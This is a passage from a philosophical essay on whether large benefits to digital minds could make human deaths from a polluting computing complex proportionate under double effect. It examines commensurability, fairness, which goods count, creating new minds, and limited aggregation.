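Knauer held that an act lacks a commensurate reason when it undermines, in the long run and on the whole, the very value it pursues, as when a student studies for so long without rest that she ends up learning less. He did not think a commensurate reason was simply more good than harm. Kaczor objects that Knauer's own examples still involve weighing. Knauer says that we may tolerate deaths in traffic accidents only because abolishing traffic would cause still more deaths, for instance by starvation. This compares two death tolls, and a trillion digital lives would presumably outweigh 1,000 human ones in the same kind of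 comparison. Most other proportionalists weighed results openly. Louis Janssens, for example, held that we must lessen harm wherever we can.

Knauer and Janssens both suggested that they were recovering Aquinas's own view from the manuals' version of it. Kaczor argues that they were taking the manuals' changes to that view further. He seems to be right at least about proportion, since Aquinas doesn't require people defending themselves to count their attackers, as a proportionalist would have to.

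Pope John Paul II condemned proportionalism in the encyclical *Veritatis Splendor* (1993). He rejected the view that we must consider the agent's further intention or all the foreseeable consequences before calling a kind of act wrong. He taught that some acts, such as genocide, torture and slavery, are wrong whatever their results.

The encyclical grants that responsible people must consider the goods they obtain and the evils they avoid. It denies only that this is enough to settle whether a choice is right. Someone could accept both points and still judge side effects by comparing total good with total harm.

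### Goods without a common scale

Germain Grisez, working with John Finnis and Joseph Boyle, objected to the weighing itself. In *Christian Moral Principles*, Grisez argues that basic human goods have no common measure we could use, before we choose, to determine which option contains more good. His example is a couple deciding whether to spend Thanksgiving morning having a leisurely family breakfast or taking the children to a special church service. Each option offers something the other lacks, and we cannot calculate which is better.

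If he is right, *B* and *H* have no common unit. A total of life-years leaves out what people do with those years, and nobody can say how much friendship equals how much knowledge. The argument from vast benefits then fails whatever the value of *k*.

Richard McCormick, a leading American proportionalist, replied that people plainly do compare such goods. A nation that goes to war for its freedom, for example, is willing to sacrifice lives for it. "Somehow or other, in fear and trembling, we commensurate," he wrote. Grisez answered that people rank the goods by choosing between them. Once they have decided to fight, they treat freedom as the greater good, but a method of moral judgment has to guide them before they decide. McCormick also relied on spontaneous moral judgments, which he trusted more than explicit arguments, and Grisez took this as an admission that the weighing follows no rational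 procedure.

This is a good objection to anyone who claims to have such a procedure. It doesn't show that all comparisons fail, and the critics of proportionalism don't claim that it does. Moschella cites Finnis's own list of comparisons we can make, which includes comparing more of a good with less of the same good. She applies this to a runaway trolley that will kill five strangers unless someone diverts it towards one. If we know nothing else about these people, diverting the trolley secures all the value of saving one life and more, so she thinks there is no real choice to make.

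That reasoning doesn't depend on the ratio being as high as five to one. If digital lives and human lives are instances of the same good, which is far from obvious, version B looks like the same case with a trillion on one side and 1,000 on the other. Incommensurability would then give the neighbours less protection than a *k* of 10. Moschella could avoid this result because she thinks particular facts about people make their lives incommensurable again. She asks what we should say if the one person on the track were your eight-year-old daughter and the five were escaped convicts. Real engineers would know something about their neighbours, but it would be odd if the neighbours were safe only because the engineers knew who they were.

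### Fairness to the neighbours

Grisez and Moschella need another way to decide which side effects are acceptable, and both turn mainly to fairness. In Moschella's version of double effect, an agent may accept a harmful side effect if doing so breaks no other moral norm. When the benefits and harms fall on different people, she thinks the right test is usually the Golden Rule. Grisez describes a doctor who accepts harsh side effects for his patients but would not approve the same treatment for his own family. The doctor lacks a proportionate reason because he is being partial.

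Grisez suggests that the manual writers often meant something like this fairness reading, though he grants that they may sometimes have slipped into weighing. Some evidence for his view comes from a manual he cites, which appeals to justice, charity and piety, and from Gury's appeal to justice and charity. But the fairness reading is also partly a modern reconstruction. Porter (1996), in *"Direct" and "Indirect" in Grisez's Moral Theory*, observes that Grisez sometimes uses traditional language to express untraditional views.

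Moschella asks a bomber to imagine that his target stood beside a camp holding prisoners from his own army. The engineers can similarly ask whether they would still build the complex if they or their families lived downwind, and whether they would think it fair if someone else made that decision about them. In version A, the answer to both is surely no. No parent would think it fair to lose a child so that strangers could each have a pleasant minute. Version A therefore fails, although it passed the formula at a ratio of 10.

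Version B is harder. The engineers might refuse to let their own children die even to save a trillion minds, but this wouldn't prove that the project was unfair to the neighbours, because Moschella allows people some reasonable preference for themselves and their families. A more revealing test is whether they would build it beside strangers in their own city. If they would build it only beside strangers in a poor country far away, they are valuing some people's lives less than others', and the formula can't show this because *B* and *H* are the same in both places. If they would build it in either place, and could honestly call the decision fair from the neighbours' side, the fairness reading might permit version B.

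The word "honestly" is important. A fanatic who would gladly die for digital happiness could say he was treating his neighbours as he would want them to treat him. Moschella's wording offers some defence against this, since she asks whether we would think the treatment unfair, not whether we would put up with it. But to answer that, we must already have some idea of what is fair, and the Golden Rule only helps us apply that idea without favouring ourselves.

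The fairness reading also seems to need the comparisons between amounts of good and harm that it was supposed to replace. Moschella condemns bombing a tiny munitions factory in a crowded city because it would show wanton disregard for the civilians' lives. If the factory made most of the enemy's shells, the raid would kill the same civilians but do more good, and she might well judge it differently.

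Grisez's partial answer is that people discover through their feelings what they don't want others to do to them, and fairness then requires them not to do it to anyone else. The engineers can then see that a death is much worse than a missed minute of pleasure without putting the two on a numerical scale. This works well for version A if they compare one neighbour with one digital mind. It works less well for the factory, because a factory's military importance lies largely in its effects on a great many soldiers and civilians. Someone who lets that importance justify the raid is already giving weight to numbers, and has to explain why numbers should stop mattering when the beneficiaries are digital.

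### When digital minds ask the question

The Golden Rule applies to the digital minds as well as to the neighbours. In version B, a trillion existing minds face deletion unless the engineers go ahead. One of those minds could ask the neighbours whether they would think it fair to be left to die so that 1,000 other people could live. Suppose the complex were a hospital that kept a million humans alive, and its power plant gave off the same deadly fumes. Anyone who would keep the hospital open has to explain why digital minds should lose their lives for the neighbours' sake when human patients should not.

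Moschella's account might exclude digital minds from the exchange. She says fairness extends to everyone whom the basic goods can fulfil, "that is, all human persons". But a digital mind that could have basic goods such as knowledge and friendship would fit the first description without being human. Excluding it merely for that reason would look like the arbitrary favouring of one group that she condemns. Her view that pleasure is not a basic good helps the neighbours more, because it gives her another reason to reject version A, though it doesn't help them against minds that stand to lose everything.

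Gury's appeal to one's own loss could even favour the digital minds. If they ran the complex themselves, they could say that natural equity requires them to spare their neighbours only when they can do so without a proportionately serious loss, and that deletion is as serious a loss as there is. The neighbours could make the same appeal if they wanted to shut the plant down, so each side would have a reason to put its own survival first.

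One could try to settle the matter by imagining an equal chance of being anyone involved. In version B, the chance of being one of the neighbours would be about one in a billion, and almost anyone would vote to build. But this test depends on how many are on each side, and it would lead most people to the same answer as the formula. Someone who wants a test of fairness that doesn't depend on numbers would have to compare one neighbour's complaint with that of one digital mind, however many others share it. In version B both stand to lose their lives, so the Golden Rule alone doesn't show whose complaint should prevail.

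## Do all benefits count, including the happiness of minds not yet created?

Premise 2 of the argument from vast benefits holds that any gain in a digital mind's welfare can help to justify a side-effect harm. Rejecting this premise could protect the neighbours in a way that raising *k* cannot. If the complex's benefits are of a kind that cannot justify a death at all, the complex stays impermissible however large it grows.

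### Goods that cannot justify killing in war

The best-known argument for excluding some goods comes from the ethics of war. In *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, Thomas Hurka (2005) imagines a country that has a just cause for fighting and is also in a recession. War would lift its own economy and the world's, much as the Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s. Suppose the war would kill too many people to be proportionate to its just cause alone. Hurka thinks it could not be made proportionate by the economic recovery, faster scientific progress, or the satisfaction of soldiers who are tired of training and eager for combat. These are real goods, but he denies that they can help justify killing.

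Hurka counts only the goods contained in a war's just causes. Some causes, such as resisting aggression or stopping a genocide, are enough to justify going to war. Others are not enough by themselves but add weight once a sufficient cause is present. He thinks most people would have condemned a war fought only to end the Taliban's repression of Afghan women. But once the Taliban gave sufficient cause by harbouring terrorists, the prospect of better lives for women helped make the war proportionate. Hurka finds no single feature that qualifies a good for this supporting role, so he treats the qualifying goods as items on a list.

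Even a good of the right kind counts towards proportionality only if it comes about in the right way. The Gulf War of 1991 seemed for a while to have brought peace between Israelis and Palestinians closer by making the Oslo Accords possible. Hurka thinks this benefit would not have counted even if the peace had lasted, because it came from assembling a coalition of Western and Arab states rather than from liberating Kuwait.

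Hurka restricts which benefits count, but not which harms. In his view, economic damage, delayed research and soldiers' pain all make a war harder to justify, even though the corresponding benefits would not make it easier to justify. He compares this to a thumb on one side of the scale.

The law of armed conflict also restricts what can justify civilian deaths. Article 51(5)(b) of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An advantage doesn't count if it is solely political, economic or social, as Gisel notes in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, a report on a 2016 meeting of experts, so a general can't justify bombing a city by citing the jobs that rebuilding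 it will create.

Hurka holds that a military advantage has moral weight only because of the further goods it leads to. On this view, soldiers without a just cause achieve no relevant good, so they can never satisfy proportionality, and even one civilian death would be too many. If digital happiness were irrelevant in the same way, we could show that the complex was wrong without finding the correct value of *k*.

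Hurka and the lawyers disagree about distant benefits. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the treaty, which Gisel cites, disregards advantages that appear only in the long term. But Hurka thinks that if defending a country will keep its citizens self-governing a century from now, this helps to justify the defence. A war that ended all war would have an enormous point in its favour, even if the result depended on other people's later decisions not to fight. Claims of distant benefits are easy to invent, which is a good reason for a legal rule for commanders to ignore them, but a moral test can count such benefits and give them less weight because they are uncertain. So on Hurka's account, the fact that most of the promised digital welfare lies far in the future does not protect the neighbours.

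### McMahan's reply

Jeff McMahan once defended a restriction like Hurka's. He argued that if only certain goods can justify going to war, it makes no sense to count other goods toward the justification. In *Proportionality and Just Cause* (2014), he explains why he now thinks this argument was badly mistaken.

He starts by distinguishing reasons for harming someone. An attacker may be *liable* to harm, meaning that he has lost his protection against it because he is responsible for a wrongful threat. Killing him then does him no injustice. Civilians who live near a munitions factory are not liable, so a bomber who kills them needs another justification, usually a *lesser-evil justification*. On this justification, the victims still have a right not to be harmed, but respecting it would have much worse results, normally far greater harm to other people who have the same right.

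Each justification has its own test of proportionality. *Narrow proportionality* limits the harm one may do to liable people, and *wide proportionality* limits the harm one may do to people who are not liable. Hurka's restriction, which counts only the goods that belong to the just cause, applies only to the narrow test. An invading soldier is liable to harm that helps to stop the invasion. He isn't responsible for the recession, so helping to end it can't justify killing him. Bystanders are responsible for neither. The case for harming them doesn't rest on anything they have done, so there is no similar reason to restrict which goods count.

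McMahan supports this with an example. Suppose America's entry into the Second World War had caused unavoidable economic hardship to some British civilians, who were never compensated, but had brought much greater economic benefits to other British civilians or to French ones. McMahan thinks those benefits could have outweighed the hardship and made it proportionate. Economic benefits can therefore count after all, at least against economic harms.

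But Hurka's examples concern killing, and here McMahan concedes that some goods weigh nothing against the harms of war, or at least against certain types of harm, and that others weigh less than equally large goods of a different kind. Neither the exhilaration of combat nor great art inspired by a war's destruction seems able to offset harm to innocent people. He suggests that this is mainly a matter of justice, since those who gain may not deserve their gains and those who suffer may have done nothing to make themselves liable to be harmed.

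The neighbours of the computing complex have threatened nobody, so the wide test applies to them. McMahan's reply rules out one quick way of excluding digital happiness from the calculation. Such happiness might still count against noise or lost income but not against deaths.

### Does the restriction apply outside war?

Making a good one's purpose doesn't give it the power to justify killing. Digital happiness therefore need not count just because providing it is the engineers' main purpose, while the economic recovery in Hurka's example is a by-product of a war fought for other reasons. A country that started a war to end a recession would have a weaker justification than one that merely expected the recession to end, and its war would also be wrong on Hurka's account.

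The same list of relevant goods is less plausible in peacetime. Hurka thinks that protecting the world economy counts in a war's favour if the damage would result from an unjust conquest of oilfields, but not if it would result from a country's lawful decision to stop exporting its own oil. That makes sense if war is mainly a response to wrongs, but a hospital's function isn't limited in that way. Relieving pain is a good reason to build a hospital whether the pain comes from assaults or from arthritis, and it would be an equally good reason to build a complex for suffering digital minds.

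People also accept some deaths for the sake of ordinary economic goods. A city that builds a container port can predict that the lorries serving it will kill a few people over the decades, but hardly anyone would call the port impermissible for that reason alone. The city's residents share in the port's benefits, whereas the complex's neighbours get nothing. Even so, the example suggests that prosperity can sometimes help to justify a death.

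The wartime examples also do not all lack the same feature. Ending a recession relieves hardship, so it is not a *pure benefit*, meaning a gain that does not consist in preventing or relieving a harm. The soldiers' enjoyment is a pure benefit, rather like the pleasant minutes in version A. If a million soldiers would enjoy the fighting, this does nothing to justify one civilian's death, and it is not obvious why the pleasure of a trillion digital minds should help justify one either. But perhaps the soldiers' pleasure is irrelevant because it is pleasure in fighting, and perhaps art inspired by a massacre is tainted in a similar way. The digital minds' pleasure is innocent, so excluding it requires an objection to pure benefits as such.

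### Relief, survival and added happiness

The complex might relieve the suffering of minds that already exist, make existing minds happier, or create new happy minds. Relief has the best claim to count, because lesser-evil justifications normally appeal to preventing harm, and a mind in agony is clearly suffering harm. Someone who accepts that digital suffering matters could object to adding it up across many minds, but could hardly deny that it is the kind of thing that can be weighed against a death.

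It is less clear that added happiness can justify harm. McMahan asks whether a pure benefit can justify a harm when the same act brings both to the same person. It's usually easy to justify harming someone to save her from something worse, but some philosophers doubt that a pure benefit can justify harm in the same way. McMahan cites Seana Shiffrin as one of them. For example, a paramedic may break an unconscious man's ribs to restart his heart, but not to give him a better singing voice, even if the man would later think the benefit was worth the injury.

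McMahan thinks that pure benefits count, though perhaps for less than the prevention of equally large harms. One reason is that corrective justice, which deals with making up for losses that people impose on others, already rests on the assumption that a pure benefit can compensate for a loss. The other is that saving a life allows someone to go on enjoying pure benefits rather than preventing a state that is bad in itself, and a doctor may plainly cause a patient pain to save their life.

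Both reasons concern benefits to the person who suffers the harm. The patient with broken ribs receives such a benefit, unlike the neighbours of the complex. Someone could therefore accept everything McMahan says about harms and benefits within one life and still deny that one individual's pleasure can outweigh another's death. McMahan accepts that economic gains for some people can outweigh hardship for others, but hardship is much less serious than death.

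His point about saving lives is also a problem for anyone who wants to exclude pure benefits altogether. In version B, a trillion existing minds escape deletion. If survival only gives them further pure benefits, the rule would exclude those benefits, along with the years a hospital gives its human patients. Defenders of the rule could reply that death is a harm because it leaves the victim worse off than she would otherwise have been. But a digital mind that misses a pleasant minute is also slightly worse off. To count the 40 years and ignore the minute, defenders would have to rely on how much each mind stands to lose rather than on the distinction between preventing harm and giving benefits.

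A discount avoids this difficulty. If *w* is the weight of a good relative to preventing an equally large harm, the test becomes *wB* ≥ *kH*. With *k* at 10, the complex needs 400,000 weighted life-years to justify the deaths as a side effect. The table gives the smallest weight at which each version passes.

| Version | What the minds gain | Smallest passing weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | A pleasant minute each, for existing minds | About 1/5 |
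| **B** | Survival, for existing minds | 1/100,000,000 |
| **C** | Enormous added happiness, for one existing mind | 1/2,500 |
| **D** | Existence, for new happy minds | 1/100,000,000 |

Discounting pure benefits by 80% would block version A. Version C would still be justified under any discount a moderate person is likely to propose. The benefits in version B presumably need no discount, because deletion is a serious loss to whoever suffers it.

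Some projects would combine goods of different kinds. Suppose that a small power plant would kill 100 neighbours and save a billion existing minds from deletion, while a larger plant would kill 1,000, save the same minds, and also give 100 billion minds a pleasant minute. The larger plant easily passes the proportionality test if all its benefits are added together. But the pleasant minutes alone are not enough to justify the 900 additional deaths, because they come to about 190,000 life-years and the test requires 360,000.

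Frances Kamm, whose work McMahan is discussing, doubts that we may cause extra deaths in war merely to achieve extra goods of this optional kind. McMahan finds causing those deaths unobjectionable when the extra good would justify them by itself. On either view, the engineers cannot excuse the other 900 deaths by pointing to the billion lives they save.

### Creating happy minds

In version D, the beneficiaries will exist only if the engineers go ahead. *Person-affecting views* hold that morality concerns how acts affect people who exist or will exist anyway. *The Time Relative Account of Interests* quotes Jan Narveson's slogan, which favours "making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On a strict view of this kind, version D offers no benefits to weigh against the deaths. Cancelling the project would disappoint no digital mind, and building it would be wrong even if the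 fumes killed only one person.

The idea of benefiting someone by creating her seems odd. McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, points out that existing cannot be *better* for a person than never existing, because if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. He thinks existing can still be *good* for her, and calls this a noncomparative benefit. For someone who exists anyway, 20 more years of life are a comparative benefit, because she would be worse off without them.

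To see whether this difference matters, McMahan considers what the people affected could think about our choice. Suppose we can either add 20 years to the life of someone who will exist in any case and would otherwise die at 60, or cause a person who will live to 80 to exist instead of a different person who would live to 60. If we choose the second option, the first person will die at 60 and can bitterly reflect that he lost 20 years when the alternative would have been worse for nobody. If we extend his life instead, no one can have a similar thought. The contrast is starker in Version D, where 1,000 neighbours have a complaint against the engineers if they build the complex and nobody has one if they don't.

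Most people who see no reason to create happy lives still think there is a reason not to create miserable ones. Philosophers call this pair of beliefs the *procreation asymmetry*. If it is correct, the happiness of the new minds in version D would not count in favor of the project, but any misery would count against it. If one in a million of the new lives went badly, the complex would create a million miserable lives, and the engineers would have strong reason not to build it even on an empty plain.

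The strict asymmetry is hard to accept because nearly every happy life contains some suffering. McMahan thinks that if the suffering counts against creating a life and the happiness doesn't count in favour, it may rarely be permissible to have children, unless they benefit other people enough to make up for what they will suffer. Defenders can reply that the happiness in a life cancels out its suffering without giving anyone a reason to create the life. But McMahan argues in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist* that the asymmetry depends on an ad hoc claim about the different ways in which good and bad states have value. He finds it more plausible that harming matters more than benefiting. This supports only a weaker asymmetry, on which we have some reason to create happy lives.

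Other cases count against the strict view. If we are going to create one of two equally happy people, and one would live to 80 and the other to 60, we seem to have a reason to choose the longer life, even though neither choice would be worse for anyone. Shulman and Bostrom add that a strict person-affecting view gives us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. They also describe versions of the asymmetry on which we must keep the total welfare of the future above zero. Someone who holds such a view might even regard version D as urgent if the future would otherwise contain much misery.

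The weaker asymmetry is easier to believe, but it gives the neighbours almost no protection. Even if we discounted the benefits of being created by 99.99%, version D would still pass the test by a factor of ten thousand.

A better defence gives the happiness of possible minds a restricted role. McMahan suggests that the reason to give a new person a larger benefit rather than a smaller one may be stronger than the reason to create anyone at all. One could go further and say that possible happiness matters when we choose which minds to create, but can never justify killing someone who already exists. This fits the choice between the 60-year life and the 80-year life, and it rules out version D. The view would be more satisfying if it explained why a genuine reason should have no force against certain harms. But anyone who agrees that economic benefits can outweigh economic hardship, and that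 the thrill of combat can't outweigh a civilian's death, already accepts a similar restriction.

Suppose the engineers aren't sure which view is right, but think there is a 1% chance that creating happy lives counts fully. If they multiply the benefit by that probability, Version D offers 400 billion expected life-years, a million times the amount required. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that some ways of handling moral uncertainty would lead us to spend everything on creating super-beneficiaries, even if we thought this probably wasn't the best use of our resources. They find it more plausible to reserve at least some resources for existing humans, even if we thought spending everything on new minds was probably best.

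### Creating the minds first

Doubts about whether creating happy minds counts as a benefit protect the neighbours only until those minds exist. Shulman and Bostrom note that the complications of person-affecting views no longer arise once super-beneficiaries exist, because their lives can then go better or worse. This suggests that the engineers could get round the restriction by creating the trillion minds on a small, clean system, running each for one second, and pausing them. That would take about 32,000 years of digital life in total, less than a billionth of what version D provides. It would also turn version D into version B, because a trillion existing minds would each lose 40 years unless the complex went ahead.

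On a person-affecting view, creating the minds can be wrong. Shulman and Bostrom point out that on such a view we would have a duty not to create super-beneficiaries if doing so would harm existing people. Nicholas Agar has argued along similar lines against creating "posthumans" whose claims could override ours. The engineers foresee from the start that their plan will kill 1,000 people, and the plan benefits nobody who would have existed anyway.

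Even if we condemn the plan, we still have to decide what to do once somebody has begun it. The minds are not to blame for how they were created, and they have as much to lose as minds created innocently. Hurka discusses the idea that fighters who hide among civilians take on much of the responsibility for the civilians' deaths. By similar reasoning, the engineers would bear the responsibility if they had to delete the minds, and they couldn't blame the neighbours for refusing to die, but a trillion deletions would be just as bad whoever was responsible.

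Version B could also arise without a devious plan. Shulman and Bostrom think that economic pressure could lead firms to erase obsolete minds very often and replace them with newer ones. Such minds could be psychologically mature and able to live for a long time, yet have little time left unless someone paid for more. A firm might create a trillion of them for ordinary business reasons and later discover that only a polluting power plant could keep them running.

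The order of events could also remove the person-affecting objection to creating digital minds. Suppose the firm creates the minds 150 years before it needs the power plant. This changes history enough that the humans living near the site are different people from those who would otherwise have lived there. They owe their existence to the firm's decision, so that decision has not made them worse off. Shulman and Bostrom observe that in such a case we would presumably have no person-affecting duty to avoid creating the minds.

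A rule about creation could close some of these gaps. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if humans could produce a baby every few minutes, a society might require prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs. A similar rule could forbid firms to create digital minds until they had a safe way to power them for the minds' expected lifespans. This would protect humans by preventing version B from arising. But if a firm broke the rule, the trillion minds would still exist, and their survival would be a relevant good.

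## Can many small benefits add up to justify a death?

Version A of the computing complex gives a trillion existing digital minds one pleasant minute each and kills 1,000 neighbours. Requiring a higher ratio of benefit to harm, or discounting pure benefits, can rule this out, but not if the number of minds is large enough. To condemn it however many minds there are, one has to reject premise 3, which says that gains to different individuals add up to a total that decides whether a harm is proportionate. Of the philosophers who reject this premise, a few allow no adding at all, and most let serious claims add up but ignore trivial ones.

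### No one experiences the sum

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, considers whether to give a life-saving drug to one patient or share it among five. Most people think the five should have it. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an even chance, even if there were fifty people on one side.

He calls the one patient David and supposes that the drug belongs to him. We might urge David to give it up because five deaths are worse than one. Taurek expects him to ask, "Worse for whom?" David's death would be worse for David, and none of the five could reasonably ask him to die for that one person's sake. Taurek thinks that asking on behalf of the group adds nothing. If David may keep the drug, a friend who owned it could give it to him, and Taurek concludes that nobody has a duty to save the five merely because there are more of them. (He sets aside special duties, such as those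 of a doctor who has promised someone the drug.)

The argument rests on the claim that when five people die, nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's. Similarly, a large number of minor headaches "does not add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine". Taurek would save five objects from a fire rather than one, because he cares about objects for their value to him and can add that value up. But he cares about a person's loss because of what it means to that person.

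One can agree that nobody experiences the sum and still think the numbers matter. Sanders (1988) argues against Taurek in *Why the numbers should sometimes count* that numbers are always relevant and sometimes decisive. The fifth patient has as much to lose as the first, and it would be strange if her presence gave us no further reason to help her group. Taurek's point about experience is more persuasive when the losses are very unequal, as they are in version A.

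T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known case of that kind in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in a television station's transmitter room. His hand is mashed and he is receiving extremely painful shocks, though his injury won't get worse if he waits. Rescuing him means turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. He argues that no viewer could justify Jones's agony to him by citing the match, and that adding more viewers doesn't strengthen the justification.

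Not everyone shares this reaction. In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) joked during the tournament that although some Harvard philosophers might act straight away, the example fails as an appeal to common moral convictions. Version A is a much clearer case. In the World Cup example, each viewer would miss fifteen minutes while Jones faces an hour of pain, but in Version A each digital mind would miss only one minute while each neighbour loses 40 years.

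### The cost of never adding

Taurek doesn't claim that we must always help whoever would lose most. A stricter principle, which philosophers often trace to Thomas Nagel, does require this. It tells us to compare claims one against one and satisfy the strongest. To turn it into a reading of proportionality, let *b* be the largest gain to any one beneficiary and *h* the largest loss to any one victim. A side-effect harm is then proportionate if

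*b* ≥ *kh*

Version A rules out the death, because *h* is about 21 million times *b*. But it also rules out acts that double effect was meant to permit. Suppose a dam will burst and kill a million people unless engineers release water that will drown one person downstream. Everyone involved has 40 years left to live. If *k* is 10, someone has to gain at least 400 years before the engineers may release the water. No human being has that much at stake, so the engineers would have to let the million die. The tactical bomber could likewise never justify a civilian death by pointing to the number of lives that ending the war would save.

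Lowering *k* to 1 would let the engineers release the water, but it would also let them drown a million people to save one, because the victims' losses don't add up either. Taurek's coin toss is no better, since it would give the million people an even chance at most. Taurek might not allow even that, because the engineers would be killing someone, not just choosing whom to help. He says the five patients would be murderers if they took David's drug by force.

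Defenders of double effect therefore need a reading of its proportionality condition under which a million lives outweigh one, but a trillion pleasant minutes do not outweigh a thousand lives.

### Counting only relevant claims

*Limited aggregation* holds that claims can be added up only if each is serious enough to be weighed against the gravest competing claim. Most of its defenders think that we should prevent a large enough number of cases of paraplegia rather than one death, but that no number of mild headaches could take priority over saving a life.

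Frances Kamm introduced the idea of *irrelevant utilities*, benefits too small to affect certain choices. In her example, we have enough medicine to save either A or B from a lethal illness. If we save B, a little will be left to cure C's sore throat. Kamm thinks this should not decide whom we save, since A would then lose an equal chance of survival because of a sore throat.

Samantha Brennan applies a similar idea to rights that a large enough good can override. According to Hurka, she adds a "universal constraint" that a benefit must satisfy before it can help to justify killing. Small benefits that fail the constraint don't count towards the threshold for overriding the right, however many there are.

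The most widely discussed version is the principle that Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. It has five parts:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete if we cannot satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from our help, and the worse off she would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
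5. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

The fourth part needs an account of which claims are strong enough. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, bases his on how far people may favour themselves. Suppose you are about to become paraplegic, a stranger is about to die, and only one of you can be treated. Voorhoeve thinks it would be admirable to save the stranger, but you may save your own legs. If you were about to have a headache instead, you would have to save the stranger. He proposes that your claim is relevant when you could permissibly put it ahead of the strongest competing claim if those were the only two claims at stake.

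Each person left with a headache would have been obliged to endure it to save the dying stranger, so none of them can complain when someone else makes the same choice. The people facing paraplegia, however, are in real conflict with the stranger, and Voorhoeve resolves such conflicts by adding up the claims on each side.

### Mixed groups and fixed lines

Voorhoeve's principle has a problem when people on the same side have claims of different sizes. Suppose we can save either one person from death or ten from severe impairments, and we add someone with a mild impairment to each side. The mild claim on the dying person's side may count because it competes only with severe impairments, while the other mild claim doesn't count because it competes with a death. Patrick Tomlin objects that this gives equal claims unequal weight.

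Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, tries to solve the problem by balancing claims against each other, starting with the strongest. A claim can balance another only if the two are relevant to each other. Anyone with a strong claim also has a veto over counting claims that are trivial compared with hers, if counting them would make her lose.

In one of Steuwer's examples, mild impairments are irrelevant to severe ones, but moderate impairments are relevant to both. Ten claims at one level equal one claim at the next level up. Group A contains one severe and one moderate impairment, while group B contains ten moderate and eleven mild ones. The ten moderate claims in B balance the severe claim in A. That leaves A with one moderate claim, which B's eleven mild claims would outweigh. But the severely impaired person would then go without help for the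 sake of people with mild impairments, so on his view she can veto the mild claims, and we should save group A. Steuwer lets mild claims count when they support the person with the strongest claim, since she has no reason to object to them.

The veto would matter for a facility with several kinds of beneficiary. Suppose the power plant that kills the 1,000 neighbours also runs a hospital that saves 9,999 human patients, each with 40 years left to live. With *k* at 10, the hospital would have to save one more patient, or 40 more life-years, to justify the deaths. Under the original formula, about 21 million pleasant digital minutes would make up the difference. If Steuwer's veto applies here, the neighbours could refuse to have those minutes counted towards justifying their deaths.

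The *Threshold Approach* uses a fixed line, rather than comparisons between claims, to decide which claims are relevant. Every claim above the line counts against every other claim above it, while claims below the line never count against those above. In one version, the line depends on what human beings need for the basic activities of a good life, such as friendship, learning and creative work. Death, paralysis and the loss of a finger fall above the line, and liver spots and hangovers fall below it.

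A fixed line makes the view simpler, and adding other people to a group can't change whether a claim is relevant. But enough harms of any kind above the line can together outweigh a death. These include lost fingers and even very bad cases of flu, because serious flu interferes with thinking and moving. The line would also need redrawing for digital minds, because a list of human needs may not fit them well. An hour's interruption might be a serious loss to a fast-running mind if it stopped the mind from pursuing its projects for what it experienced as years.

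### From rescuing people to harming them

Steuwer defends his view only for choices about whom to save, and Voorhoeve considers only public action against naturally occurring harms. The engineers' case is different because their power plant kills people who would otherwise have been safe.

The exclusion of trivial claims extends easily from rescue cases to killing. Killing is normally harder to justify than letting die, so if a pleasant minute can't justify leaving someone to die, it can hardly justify killing him. It is less clear whether claims that are relevant in a rescue are also relevant when we cause the harm. Voorhoeve may be right that you are permitted to save your own legs rather than a stranger's life, but you are not permitted to run over a stranger to reach a hospital in time to save your legs. Many people would say the same even if you were hurrying to save your life.

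If a claim could help justify killing only when its holder could permissibly kill for it, then perhaps no claim would qualify, not even a claim to life. The engineers at the dam would again have to let a million people die. It seems better to use the rescue test to decide which claims count, and a high *k* to reflect how much harder it is to justify causing a death than failing to prevent one.

Hurka comes closer to the engineers' situation, because he discusses what people may do to others in their own defence. He thinks that one person may not kill an assailant to avoid being tickled, and that even a million people threatened with tickling may not kill to prevent it. But the number of people threatened can still make some difference, since a large enough group may perhaps break the assailant's arm to avoid being tickled, though one person may not.

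The tickling can therefore be weighed against a broken arm but not against a death, as limited aggregation implies. Hurka's victim is also an attacker, and attackers have less protection than bystanders. If a million people may not kill the person who is about to tickle them, they certainly may not kill someone who merely lives nearby. By the same reasoning, a trillion pleasant minutes might justify some dust or noise for the people near the complex, but not their deaths.

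### What happens to version A

Limited aggregation changes only the left side of the original formula. Let *r* be the smallest fraction of the gravest individual loss that a benefit must reach in order to count, and let *B*<sub>r</sub> be the total of the benefits that reach it. The harm is proportionate if

*B*<sub>r</sub> ≥ *kH*

This is a simplification, because Voorhoeve also considers how badly off people are, and few of the view's defenders would measure claims only in years. But it makes the difference from full aggregation easy to see, since full aggregation is the case where *r* is zero and every benefit counts.

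Each neighbour loses 40 years, or about 21 million minutes, and each digital mind gains one minute. The minutes therefore count only if *r* is no more than one in 21 million. Nobody who finds limited aggregation attractive would set it that low. If a day's headache is about as bad as losing a good day, then anyone who thinks headaches can't be weighed against a death must set *r* above roughly one in 15,000. *B*<sub>r</sub> is then zero, even with a quadrillion minds, so the complex would be wrong even if the fumes killed only one person.

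Voorhoeve's question about self-concern leads to the same answer. If one digital mind could enjoy its pleasant minute only by leaving a stranger to die, it would plainly have to give up the minute. Every one of the trillion minds is in that position, so none could reasonably complain if the engineers cancelled the project. The Threshold Approach gives the same result as long as an ordinary pleasant minute falls below its threshold, and under Steuwer's view any neighbour could veto providing the minutes.

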